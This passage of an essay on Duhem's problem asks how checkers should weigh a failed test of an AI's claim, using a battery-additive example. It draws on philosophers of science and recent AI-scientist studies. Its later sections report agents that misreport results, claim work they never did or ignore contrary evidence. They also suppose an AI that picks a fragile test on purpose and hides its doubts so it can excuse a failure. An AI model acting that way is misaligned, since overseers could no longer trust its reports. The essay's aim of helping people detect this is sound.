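Each new probability is the prior probability multiplied by the chance of the result, divided by the total of these products. After 510 cycles, H falls to 0.28 and the probability that the test was sound stays at 0.60, so the failure lowers confidence only in the answer. After 80 cycles, H stays at 0.70 and the checkers can be sure that the test was faulty. Strevens's formula gives H a probability of 0.48 in both cases, which is roughly an average over all the ways the cell could have failed. The formula is a reasonable guide when the checkers know only that the test failed,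 but the fuller calculation is better if they have some idea of what results a false answer and a faulty test would each produce.

### The Newstein effect

A failed prediction can also lower confidence in whoever made it. Strevens imagined a brilliant but controversial scientist called Newstein, who says that a hypothesis is true and predicts a certain result. People who don't know Newstein's reasons for either claim will trust the hypothesis more if the result appears and less if it doesn't.

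This effect is likely to be large for an answerer, because the checkers may believe H mainly on its word. Suppose they think there is a two-thirds chance that it is reliable on battery chemistry. A reliable answerer's claims are right 90% of the time and an unreliable one's 30%, so the checkers give any single claim a probability of 0.7. When they learn that one prediction was wrong, the probability that the answerer is reliable falls from 0.67 to 0.22, and their confidence in its other claims about batteries falls from 0.7 to 0.43. This drop doesn't require a logical link between those claims and the prediction, so it also applies to answers the checkers have not tested.

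The checkers shouldn't just add this fall to the one from Strevens's formula, since both may reflect the same possibility that the answerer was wrong about the additive. They should also consider what the answerer predicted. If it had said that the additive was 70% likely to work and the test 60% likely to be sound, it would have given only a 42% chance of reaching 650 cycles, and a failure would be weak evidence that the answerer was unreliable. If the checkers later find that their cycling machine was broken, they should restore most of the trust they withdrew.

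### Dorling and the Moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to study Duhem's problem in 1979, taking examples from the history of science. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) works through one of Dorling's calculations, on a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion. The observed acceleration did not match the value that John Couch Adams had calculated from Newton's theory on the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter.

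Dorling gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the tides 0.6. He also judged the observed value 50 times more probable if tidal friction mattered than if Newton was wrong and friction was negligible. That leaves three possibilities:

- Newton right, friction matters: 0.36 × 50 = 18
- Newton wrong, friction matters: 0.04 × 50 = 2
- Newton wrong, friction negligible: 0.06 × 1 = 0.06

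Dividing by the total of 20.06 gives Newton's theory a new probability of 0.897, hardly less than before. The probability of the assumption about the tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003. With the same starting figures, Strevens's formula would give 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the assumption. The difference comes from Dorling's factor of 50, which represents the belief that no plausible rival to Newton's theory would have led anyone to expect the observed value.

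Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made a similar calculation for Prout's claim about atomic weights. They took such examples as evidence that scientists reason at least roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The examples show that it can be rational to keep a theory after a failed prediction and to become nearly certain that an auxiliary assumption was false. But someone equally confident in Newton's theory in 1859 could have used much the same arithmetic to become nearly certain that there was unseen matter near the Sun.

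### Whose probabilities?

Mayo mainly objects that the result of the calculation just reflects the probabilities the scientist put into it. If we swap the figures for Newton's theory and the assumption about the tides, the same calculation counts against Newton's theory instead of the assumption. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she argues that Duhem's problem then returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities. Some of them are very hard to justify. For Dorling's factor of 50, we have to imagine what odds scientists would have offered on the exact size of the effect before anyone had discovered it. His figure of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those nobody had thought of.

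She illustrates the danger with the physicist Oliver Lodge. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers found that starlight passing near the Sun bent about twice as much as Newton's law predicted, which was the amount Einstein's theory required. Lodge was committed to a Newtonian ether, partly because he believed it allowed him to communicate with his dead son. He was so confident in it that Bayes' rule would have made him practically certain that something other than the Sun's gravity had bent the light. His colleagues did not treat the strength of his belief as evidence of another cause.

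Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, similarly objects that if the probabilities are only one person's degrees of belief, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame one statement more than another.

These objections are right about P(H), but the odds form of Strevens's formula makes them matter less. Two people who gave the additive probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will still disagree after the failure. If they agree that the test had a 40% chance of a fault, though, and that the fault is unrelated to whether the additive works, they should both multiply their odds by 0.4. The weight of the failure then depends on P(A), and the checkers can base much of that on records, such as how often their cells leak or their machine drifts. They have no records for a fault nobody has thought of, so part of P(A) will always be a matter of judgement.

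### Testing the auxiliaries instead

Mayo thinks scientists should settle the blame by testing each suspected fault separately, not by comparing degrees of belief. Each test should use a procedure that would very probably have detected the fault if it had been there. If such a procedure finds nothing, the fault was probably absent. A claim that a fault is to blame must itself pass a severe test, and scientists' opinion of H plays no part in either case.

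Mayo compares this with a doctor who tests for a throat infection. The doctor doesn't have to list everything else that could cause the symptoms, or decide how probable each one is. Duhem used the doctor to illustrate how hard it is to take a theory apart, and Mayo uses the same comparison to make the opposite point.

Her main example is the three years or so after the 1919 eclipse, when defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the bending of the light. Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air and made it act as a lens. His critics replied that this would have needed a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that the lens effect would in any case have been far too small. Critics raised the same two kinds of objection to the other proposals, arguing that the suggested cause was too weak or, if it was strong enough, should have had other effects that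 nobody saw.

Einstein's supporters also had to explain one set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, that pointed to Newton's value. Arthur Eddington and others rejected these photographs because, they said, the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers at Sobral had recorded a serious change of focus when they developed the plates. To measure the bending of light, they needed to know this change to within 0.03 millimetres, but they did not know it that precisely for these plates. Newton's defenders had strong motives to challenge this explanation, but Mayo argues that they could not, because it relied on a standard method of analysis that both sides accepted.

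Mayo's 1996 chapter distinguishes having good evidence that an auxiliary was false from merely lacking the evidence to rule that out. She thinks the Moon's acceleration alone justified only the second, weaker conclusion, so Dorling's 0.003 is too extreme. In the battery case, if nobody has measured the water, the checkers can't conclude that damp ruined the test, but they can't yet conclude that the additive is useless either.

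Mayo's approach also explains why searching for an excuse after a failed test is a problem. Suppose a researcher who believes that a chemical causes lung cancer finds no extra cases among people exposed to it, then searches the data and discovers that these people took more vitamins, which might have protected them. This explanation fits the data, but the researcher would probably have found some such factor even if the chemical were harmless. The battery checkers face the same problem if the answerer goes through their records after the failure. If the records contain 40 independent readings, each with a 5% chance of looking abnormal by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

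### Objections to severe tests

Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, rejects the Bayesian solution even more firmly than Mayo does. He complains that it lets people lower their confidence in an auxiliary without explaining the result. He argues that the defender of H must find a replacement auxiliary that explains the result, has independent support, and preserves the old one's correct predictions. He says scientists should also try replacing H, or both H and the auxiliary, and then prefer the combination that is better tested and explains more. If no combination is good enough, they should suspend belief about both H and A. His example is the search for Neptune, in which Le Verrier and Adams did not stop at blaming an auxiliary.

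But Laudan also thinks Mayo's method leaves large theories untested. To say that Einstein's theory passed a severe test in 1919, we would need to know that it would probably have failed the test if it were false. We don't know that, because any number of other theories might predict the same bending of light. Mayo accepts this and treats the eclipse as a severe test of a narrower claim about how much the light bent. Laudan considers that a change of subject. He would instead call a theory severely tested if it has passed tests that its known rivals failed and has not failed any that they passed.

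Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers that Laudan's procedure already depends on hers, because checking for independent evidence for a new auxiliary requires a way to tell a good test of it from a bad one. She adds that the alternatives to a hypothesis H are manageable when the question is narrow. If H is the claim that a factor is responsible for at least a certain share of an effect, "not H" is only the claim that its share is smaller.

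Laudan has a point about Einstein's theory, but his objection matters much less for the battery, because the claim that the additive adds at least 30% is already narrow. If it is false, the additive adds less than that. His objection would apply in full if the answerer wanted the checkers to accept a general theory of why electrolytes decay.

Howson criticized Mayo's method for ignoring how common something was to begin with. Dethier illustrates the argument in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test for it gives a wrong result 5% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is only about 2%, because false positives far outnumber true ones. So a hypothesis can apparently pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false.

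Mayo replied that her methods are for hypotheses that have no known frequency. When the frequency is known, as it is for the disease, she would use it too. She also used one of Howson's examples against him. In it, 999 students in 1,000 are not ready for college. Ready students always pass an admissions test, and others pass 5% of the time. If a student called Mary passes, Bayes' rule still gives a 98% probability that she is not ready. She would have been judged unready whatever her score, so the procedure gave her no chance to show otherwise. Dethier concludes that Howson misunderstood the statistical theory he was attacking, but that Mayo's arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already sympathise with it.

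Checkers should probably use frequencies where they have them. If only one bottle of electrolyte in 1,000 is damp, and the moisture meter is wrong 5% of the time, a single "damp" reading is weak support for the excuse, though the failed battery test makes a damp bottle somewhat more likely than usual. A second reading from a different instrument would be worth having. Checkers have no comparable frequency for H, because nobody has recorded how often compounds like additive X do what an answerer claims.

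### Calibrating before the test

Sober compares only how probable the observed result is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption. In this way he tries to avoid both subjective priors and the dispute about severity. In his example, a man has tested positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two test kits the clinic used. The first kit gives a positive result for 997 of 1,000 people with the disease and 2 of 1,000 without it. For the second kit, the figures are 990 and 5.

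The positive result favours the hypothesis that the man has tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the clinic used the first kit and 198 to 1 if it used the second, so it is strong evidence that he has the disease either way. It is only weak evidence about which kit the clinic used. If he has the disease, the result favours the first kit by 997 to 990, and if he doesn't, it favours the second by 5 to 2. The same observation can therefore greatly change confidence in a hypothesis and barely change confidence in an auxiliary assumption, contrary to the strongest versions of Duhem's and Quine's claims.

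The method works because the makers had already tried both kits on people whose condition they knew. Sober points out that Galileo similarly tried his telescope on ships' flags and distant inscriptions, which he could check by other means, before he used it to look for moons around Jupiter. People at the time could fairly ask whether a telescope that was accurate across a harbour was also accurate across the solar system. Checkers should likewise ask whether an instrument's calibration holds under the conditions of the test, since a cycling machine that reads correctly over ten cycles may drift over 500.

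This approach compares two hypotheses from the table above: "useless additive, sound test", which gives about 510 cycles a 10% chance, and "working additive, faulty test", which gives it 3%. The result favours the first by about 3 to 1, whatever anyone thought of the additive beforehand. But the answerer can propose a specific fault, such as damp that wore out the cells even though the additive worked. That explanation predicts 507 cycles and fits the result as well as the useless additive does, so the comparison is roughly even until the checkers run damp cells without the additive. Sober's method also needs definite alternatives, because "Newton's theory is false" does not give any particular orbit a definite probability. He does not think philosophy can tell scientists which alternatives are worth working out.

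In the laboratory, these rivals would mostly recommend the same things. Mayo wants a severe test of each suspected fault, and Sober wants instruments with known error rates. Laudan, who agrees with Mayo on this point, wants independent evidence for any replacement auxiliary. A Bayesian wants P(A) to be high and well founded, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the probability of H after a failure from 0.48 to 0.02. All of them would have the checkers measure the water and calibrate the cycling machine, preferably before the run. They disagree when nobody can check an auxiliary any more, for instance because the leftover electrolyte has gone. A Bayesian can still act on a probability, whereas Mayo and Laudan would say the evidence does not yet justify a verdict.

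### Keeping a belief without bias

Gershman argues that correct updating can lead someone to keep a belief despite contrary evidence. People often take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. Someone who starts out 99% sure of H and 60% sure of the test should still be about 97.5% sure of H after the test fails. Even three independent failures should leave that person about 86% sure, whereas someone who started at 70% should be down to 13%. An observer who saw only how little the first person's confidence changed after one failure might wrongly suspect bias.

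Gershman adds that this robustness is strongest when people expect only a few of the possible auxiliary explanations to be probable and prefer explanations that make the observed result nearly certain. The result then eliminates most of the alternatives, and the remaining ones look as if they were invented to explain it. He cites evidence that people think this way. In an experiment by Schulz and Sommerville (2006), for example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that the cause was unreliable.

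He doesn't deny that motivated reasoning exists, and correct updating doesn't fix a bad starting point. If the 99% had no basis, neither does the 97.5%. But checkers can't conclude that an answerer is biased just because it still defends H after a failure. They need to know how confident it was in the answer and in the test before the result came in.

Those earlier figures limit what the answerer can reasonably say afterwards. Suppose it had put the probability of H at 0.7 and the probability that the test was sound at 0.95. After the failure, Strevens's formula puts H at about 0.10 and the chance that the test was faulty at only about 0.15. A result of 510 cycles should lower H further, because a useless additive would give nearly the same result. An answerer that still puts H at 0.7 has made a mistake, unless it has new evidence about the test, such as a measurement showing that the electrolyte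 was wet.

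## What changes when the AI that gives the answer also designs the test?

Wiener designed the optical experiment that seemed to refute Neumann, and Poincaré found the assumption that could save Neumann's hypothesis. Scientific disputes often divide the work this way. Someone who doubts a claim picks a test whose assumptions they trust, and the claim's defenders can use only the weaknesses that test happens to have. An AI that proposes the test of its own answer also chooses those weaknesses. Scientists often test their own ideas too, but their colleagues usually know the field well enough to design a better test, while people checking an answer they could not have found themselves may not.

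### AI systems that already do this

R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project in which AI did most of the planning and analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a copper-based reaction that drug chemists rely on but struggle to run reliably, and proposed that a mild oxidant would improve it. Maria, an AI system from the chemistry company Molecule.one, turned the idea into laboratory procedures, ran them on automated equipment and analysed the results. GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the data and proposed a second round. People wrote the prompts and approved the experiments with minor corrections.

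The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When human chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, 11 pairs gave higher yields. The hypothesis did well, so nobody had to decide what a failure would have meant. If the yields had stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would have analysed the failure of its own idea in an experiment that another AI had planned.

Other laboratories divide the work differently. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, a language model helped to design the experiments, and robots largely carried them out, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which separate AI agents propose questions, run experiments and review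 the work, within safety limits that people set. People have a larger role with Google's Co-Scientist; according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), expert scientists guided the laboratory tests of its ideas for leukaemia drugs and decided which to run first.

Human approval can also be limited. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the full experimental plans, including the baselines and the measures of success, and people gave only high-level approval.

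### Four differences from an ordinary dispute

An AI that designs the test also chooses which auxiliary assumptions the test rests on. For additive X, it could tell the checkers to put the compound in the company's ordinary cells and cycle them beside untreated cells from the same batch. Or it could specify a new salt, a 30-hour drying step and an electrode coating that the company has never used. Both procedures test the claim about the additive, and the AI might predict 650 cycles for either one. But the checkers have years of records on their ordinary cells and none on the coating.

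The answerer may also know better than the checkers which auxiliary assumptions are weak. Suppose its training data included reports that traces of copper break down compounds like additive X. The checkers, who have never heard of this, might be 95% confident in a test when the answerer has reason to be only 60% confident in it.

Statisticians have begun to study tests run by someone with private knowledge. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) treats the problem as one of adverse selection, in which the better-informed party decides whether a deal is worth entering. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to a drug company that runs a trial and can stop it at any time. They work out which payment rules prevent a company with a useless drug from expecting a profit, however it decides when to stop. In their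 model, the company pays to enter the trial and loses that money if the drug does badly. The AI that gives the answer has nothing comparable to lose, because the checkers pay for the cells.

An AI system can also produce excuses much more easily than a person can. Le Verrier had to calculate an orbit to make his case for an unseen planet. An answerer can write 40 explanations for the 510 cycles in a few minutes, and work some of them out in enough detail to predict roughly that number. The checkers still need most of a year to test one of them with a new run. A long list of possible faults should not in itself make the checkers think a faulty test is more likely, because their confidence in the whole test was supposed to allow for all of them. But if the list includes faults they had never considered, they have a reason to lower that confidence, though it is hard to know by how much.

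Finally, the checkers may ask the answerer to interpret the failure. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents that do similar work at the company Westermo. They collect the logs of tests that failed overnight and report the most likely cause with an uncalibrated confidence rating. Unlike those agents, an answerer that explains why additive X fell short is judging its own claim.

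### Error, habit and strategy

An AI may propose a fragile test simply because it is bad at designing tests. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that AI agents often don't know which experiment would distinguish their hypothesis from its rivals until someone has supplied much of the design. For example, an agent may change the method, the dataset and a setting at once, then credit its own idea with the improvement.

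It can be hard to tell from the results whether the tests were any good. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent gave each of its hypotheses a probability, tested them and revised the probabilities. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was supported in the end. The paper leaves open whether the agent was confident only when it should have been, or whether it didn't test its favoured hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

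Training could also give a system a habit of defending its answers. Developers train language models partly by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. If the raters prefer a confident defence to a retraction, training will strengthen that habit, even if nobody intends it and the system has no plan to mislead. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) finds undisciplined reasoning in current systems across quite different kinds of task.

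A system might instead choose a fragile test deliberately, so that a failure would be easy to excuse. It would have to aim to protect its answer, predict how the checkers would react to a failure, and keep its doubts about the test to itself. But an answerer that designs tests badly and defends its answers out of habit will leave the checkers in the same position, with 510 cycles, several doubtful auxiliary assumptions and a fluent explanation. The remedy depends on the cause, because a careless answerer can list the weak assumptions if somebody asks before the run, but one that chose them on purpose may leave out the most important.

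### What a fragile test gains and costs

Suppose again that the probability of H is 0.7. A true answer passes exactly when all the auxiliaries are true, and a false answer has a 5% chance of passing. The checkers can compare a sturdy test, whose auxiliaries have a 95% chance of all being true, with a fragile test, whose auxiliaries have a 60% chance.

In the sturdy test, the probability that the answer is true and passes is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability that it is false and passes is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. A pass therefore raises H to 0.665 / 0.68, or about 0.98. The same method gives the other figures:

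| | Sturdy test (0.95) | Fragile test (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 32% | 57% |
| H after a pass | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| H after a failure | 0.11 | 0.50 |

With the weak auxiliaries, a pass still supports the answer almost as strongly, because a false answer rarely passes either test. But a failure counts much less against the answer, because a true answer now fails 40% of the time instead of 5%. The answerer therefore gets nearly full credit if the cells reach 650 cycles and loses much less if they don't, though the test fails more often.

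Checkers who know these figures are not misled, since their average confidence after either test, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.70. But an answerer whose undisclosed confidence is low can still gain from the fragile test. If the additive is useless, it has a 5% chance of passing either test, but failing the fragile one leaves the checkers' confidence at 0.50 instead of 0.11. An answerer with good grounds for confidence has reason to choose the sturdy test, which a true answer passes 95% of the time. Choosing a fragile test when a sturdier one would have cost about the same is therefore weak evidence against the answer, though it may only show that the answerer designs tests badly.

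The checkers are misled if their trust in the test depends on its result. Suppose the test is sturdy and they count a pass in full, but after a failure the answerer persuades them that the auxiliaries were only 60% likely to be true. Their confidence will then end up at 0.98 in 68% of cases and at 0.50 in the other 32%, an average of about 0.82. Just agreeing to run the test would raise their expected confidence from 0.70 to 0.82, which no sound way of weighing evidence can do.

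### Running the test again

Frequent failures need not hurt an answerer if the checkers agree to repeat the test each time it fails. Over ten independent attempts at the fragile test, a true answer is almost certain to pass at least once. A false answer passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If the checkers learn only that one of the ten attempts succeeded, the probability of H rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.40), or about 0.85. If they instead dismiss every earlier failure as a faulty test and treat the successful run as the only one, they will put the probability at 0.97.

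They can do better by keeping count of the failures. Each failure of the fragile test multiplies the odds of H by 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42, and a pass multiplies them by 0.6/0.05 = 12. The probability of H is 0.92 after one failure and a pass, and 0.68 after three failures and a pass. After nine failures and a pass, it is about 0.01, because a true answer would hardly ever fail nine independent tests in a row.

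Ten battery runs in a row would take almost nine years, which discourages repeating a failed test until it passes, although a company could run ten cells side by side. When the test is a computer program, ten attempts may take an afternoon. Unless the checkers limit the number of reruns beforehand, a false answer has a good chance of eventually passing.

### POPPER

A system called POPPER, after the philosopher, has a statistical defence against this problem. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built it to test hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. It works in rounds:

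1. A design agent derives a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and plans a test of it. The agent knows what the available datasets contain, but it has no access to the full data.
2. Another AI model scores how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the gene has no such effect.
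4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, another measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. In the published example, the e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value.
5. If the running product reaches 10, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it plans another test, up to a maximum of three or five in the main experiments.

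The threshold of 10 limits false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however many tests the agents run. This holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid. In trials on three sets of hypotheses, POPPER wrongly validated between 8% and 10% of the false ones. When Huang and colleagues combined the p-values by an older method, the error rate was between 17% and 31%.

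Despite its name, POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis rather than the AI's hypothesis, so a successful "falsification" supports the idea under test. A disappointing result has a mild effect, since even the worst possible p-value, 1, only halves the running product. Any p-value below 0.25 increases it.

In the published ZAP70 run, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which put the product at 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047 and raised the product to about 31, well past the threshold. That total is half what the formula gives for the three completed tests, as if the third test had been counted as a p-value of 1. The general procedure is more lenient, since it records a test that the agent cannot complete as a failed attempt and moves on.

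One instruction does prevent excuses. The AI model that writes the final summary must report the hypothesis as "False" if the tests have not rejected the null hypothesis, even if the model would otherwise call the hypothesis true. But this "False" means "not shown", because POPPER limits how often people accept a false hypothesis and sets no limit on how often they reject a true one. It validated only about 60% of the true hypotheses, so it reported roughly 40% of them as false. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.7, a verdict of "False" should lower it only to about 0.51, almost the same as after a failure of the fragile battery test.

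Huang and colleagues found no sign that AI agents had manipulated an analysis to get a significant result. They had an AI model classify 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The most common problems were misread p-values, at 36%, and ineffective tests, at 28%.

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes a variant that counts contradictions. Each candidate explanation comes with a next step and a predicted result, stated so that a different result would refute it. The system marks an explanation each time a result contradicts its prediction, and retires it at the second mark. Failures therefore count, but the rule is reliable only if the auxiliary assumptions are. If each test had a 60% chance of being sound, a true explanation would fail its first two tests 16% of the time. At 95%, that would happen about once in 400 cases.

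### Adversarial experiments

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI has made it too easy to support a claim. A coding agent can test each program it writes and discard the ones that fail, but an agent that analyses scientific data has no such check. It can change which people it includes or which factors it adjusts for, and each change may produce another plausible explanation that, if false, can only be eliminated by new experiments.

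In one demonstration, two AI agents analysed the same American health survey. One was asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found essentially no association, with a p-value of 0.855.

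The two analyses are statistically compatible, because the second agent's margin of error includes the first agent's estimate, and the effect is tiny in either case. But someone who read only one report would reach a different conclusion from someone who read only the other, which is enough to support the argument.

Fa and Culjak propose that nobody should treat such a result as complete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but they preferred to spend the time writing papers. An agent that can produce an analysis for almost nothing can attack one just as cheaply. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but object that its current version only analyses existing databases. In one false positive, POPPER found a strong signal for a gene in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2,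 and counted it as evidence that the gene regulates interleukin-2. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that could expose such mistakes.

Their proposal concerns claims that lack experimental support, but its argument about effort also applies to excuses for a failed test. If an answerer can list 40 reasons why the battery test might have failed, it can list them before the run, when the checkers can still measure the water and replace a doubtful batch of additive.

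But an AI critic will not settle the matter by itself. The vitamin D demonstration suggests that an agent told to find fault with a true claim could also find a defensible way to do it. A second model may also overlook the same things as the first. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses. The critic's objections are most useful when they lead to a measurement.

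### The case for letting an AI troubleshoot

An answerer's explanation of a failure is worth considering, since it may know more than anyone else about what could have gone wrong. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers troubleshooting an important ability for AI systems that do science. He thinks a system should neither treat every discrepancy as a refutation nor blame every failure on the equipment. It should propose diagnostic experiments, such as a run with a known effect or a repeat on a different machine. Sometimes checking the apparatus is more informative than testing the theory again.

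A recent chemistry project shows how checkers who refuse to consider excuses for a failed test can give up on an idea too early. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Maria proposed a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. Maria planned 384 experiments, chemists adjusted them, and a robotic laboratory ran them. The planned reaction almost never happened. Anyone who treated the results as hundreds of independent failures would have abandoned the idea.

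The chemists then found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. One experiment without the problematic ingredient had worked. After the team replaced it and adjusted other conditions, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, followed by six of seven in the final round. The new runs confirmed that the test had been at fault. But the chemists made the diagnosis, and neither they nor the AI had noticed the incompatibility beforehand.

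AI systems have a mixed record at finding such faults. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), language-model agents prepared the fine metal tip of a microscope that images surfaces atom by atom, but they needed human help, mainly when something unexpected happened. The paper also cites another experiment in which an agent could miss how a small calibration error affected a later measurement. Such an agent might reject a true answer because it didn't recognize that the test was faulty.

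Troubleshooting seems to work better within limits. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that handled 203 measurements of how thin films transmit light. The standard analysis failed on 20. The agent could adjust only settings that people had defined in advance, and it had to record its reasons. It recovered a value for 16 of the 20 and reported none for the other four, where no reliable value was available. It was not testing a hypothesis of its own, which probably made it easier to report no value.

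The checkers could set similar limits for the battery. The AI that gave the answer could suggest any fault to explain the result, but someone else would take the measurement, and the 510-cycle result would stand unless the measurement supported that explanation.

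## Do current AI systems explain away results that go against them?

Suppose the checkers tell the answerer that cells with additive X lasted 510 cycles instead of the predicted 650. The answerer could ignore the result and keep recommending the additive. It could misread the result, for instance by treating 510 cycles as a success because ordinary cells last 500. Or it could excuse the result, accepting that 510 contradicts the prediction but blaming the electrolyte or the cycling machine.

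Only an excuse raises Duhem's problem, because an answerer that ignores or misreads the result does not try to identify which statement was false. The remedies differ too. The checkers can deal with an ignored result by insisting on a reply, and with a misread one by agreeing beforehand what each outcome would mean, but an answerer can satisfy both demands and still make excuses. Researchers have found a good deal of evidence that AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) ignore and misread results, but much less evidence about excuses.

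### Unused evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, published in April 2026, reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids.

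To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests and evidence in 626 transcripts and draw links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. They then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis. Only 26% of the transcripts included a hypothesis that the agent revised because evidence had refuted it.

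The 68% is the share of transcripts in which an agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in 81% of its transcripts and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%, yet Claude revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% and GPT-OSS-120B in 13%. An agent that takes more measurements has more results to leave unused. The rate of unused evidence was highest in the procedural tasks (82%), where an unused reading may do no harm, and was 60% in tasks that required hypotheses. The 26% is also a share of all transcripts, including any in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis.

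The researchers also looked for transcripts in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. They found this in 23% of transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures are less prominent but closer to what the checkers need to know, though they still mix two kinds of behaviour. The labels had no category for blaming the test, so an agent that blamed a contradiction on a faulty instrument could look the same as one that ignored it.

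Three experts checked the labels on 25 of the transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But missing labels are harder to spot than wrong ones, and the labelling model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about. Each missing link can make a piece of evidence look unused, so the true figure may be lower than 68%. Newer models have since replaced all three tested. The researchers found that the choice of model affected performance far more than the software around it, which is a reason to expect different figures with newer models.

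*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups, all doable in code, to their own published or forthcoming papers. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up and wrote it up as a paper. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent had claimed work it never did, had written a paper that didn't match its code, or had reported numbers that contradicted its own logs. GPT-6-Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

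The check was strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity conditions. GPT-6-Astra, the best performer, graded all the papers, including its own. The 114 failures include every kind of misreporting, not only cases where an agent hid an unwelcome result. They are still a good reason for the checkers to read the cycling machine's log themselves instead of relying on the answerer's account of it.

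*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes in more detail how this can happen. In four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper, the agents regularly reported success when the experiment had plainly failed. The researchers traced this partly to the agents evaluating experiments from summaries written during the work instead of the raw logs. The agents also went ahead with a comparison when the standard method they were comparing against was performing 95% below its published level. The battery equivalent would be testing the additive in cells that last 25 cycles without it, when they should last 500. An agent that does this has overlooked a failed auxiliary assumption, so neither a pass nor a failure would be much evidence about its idea.

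### Evidence that agents find but misread

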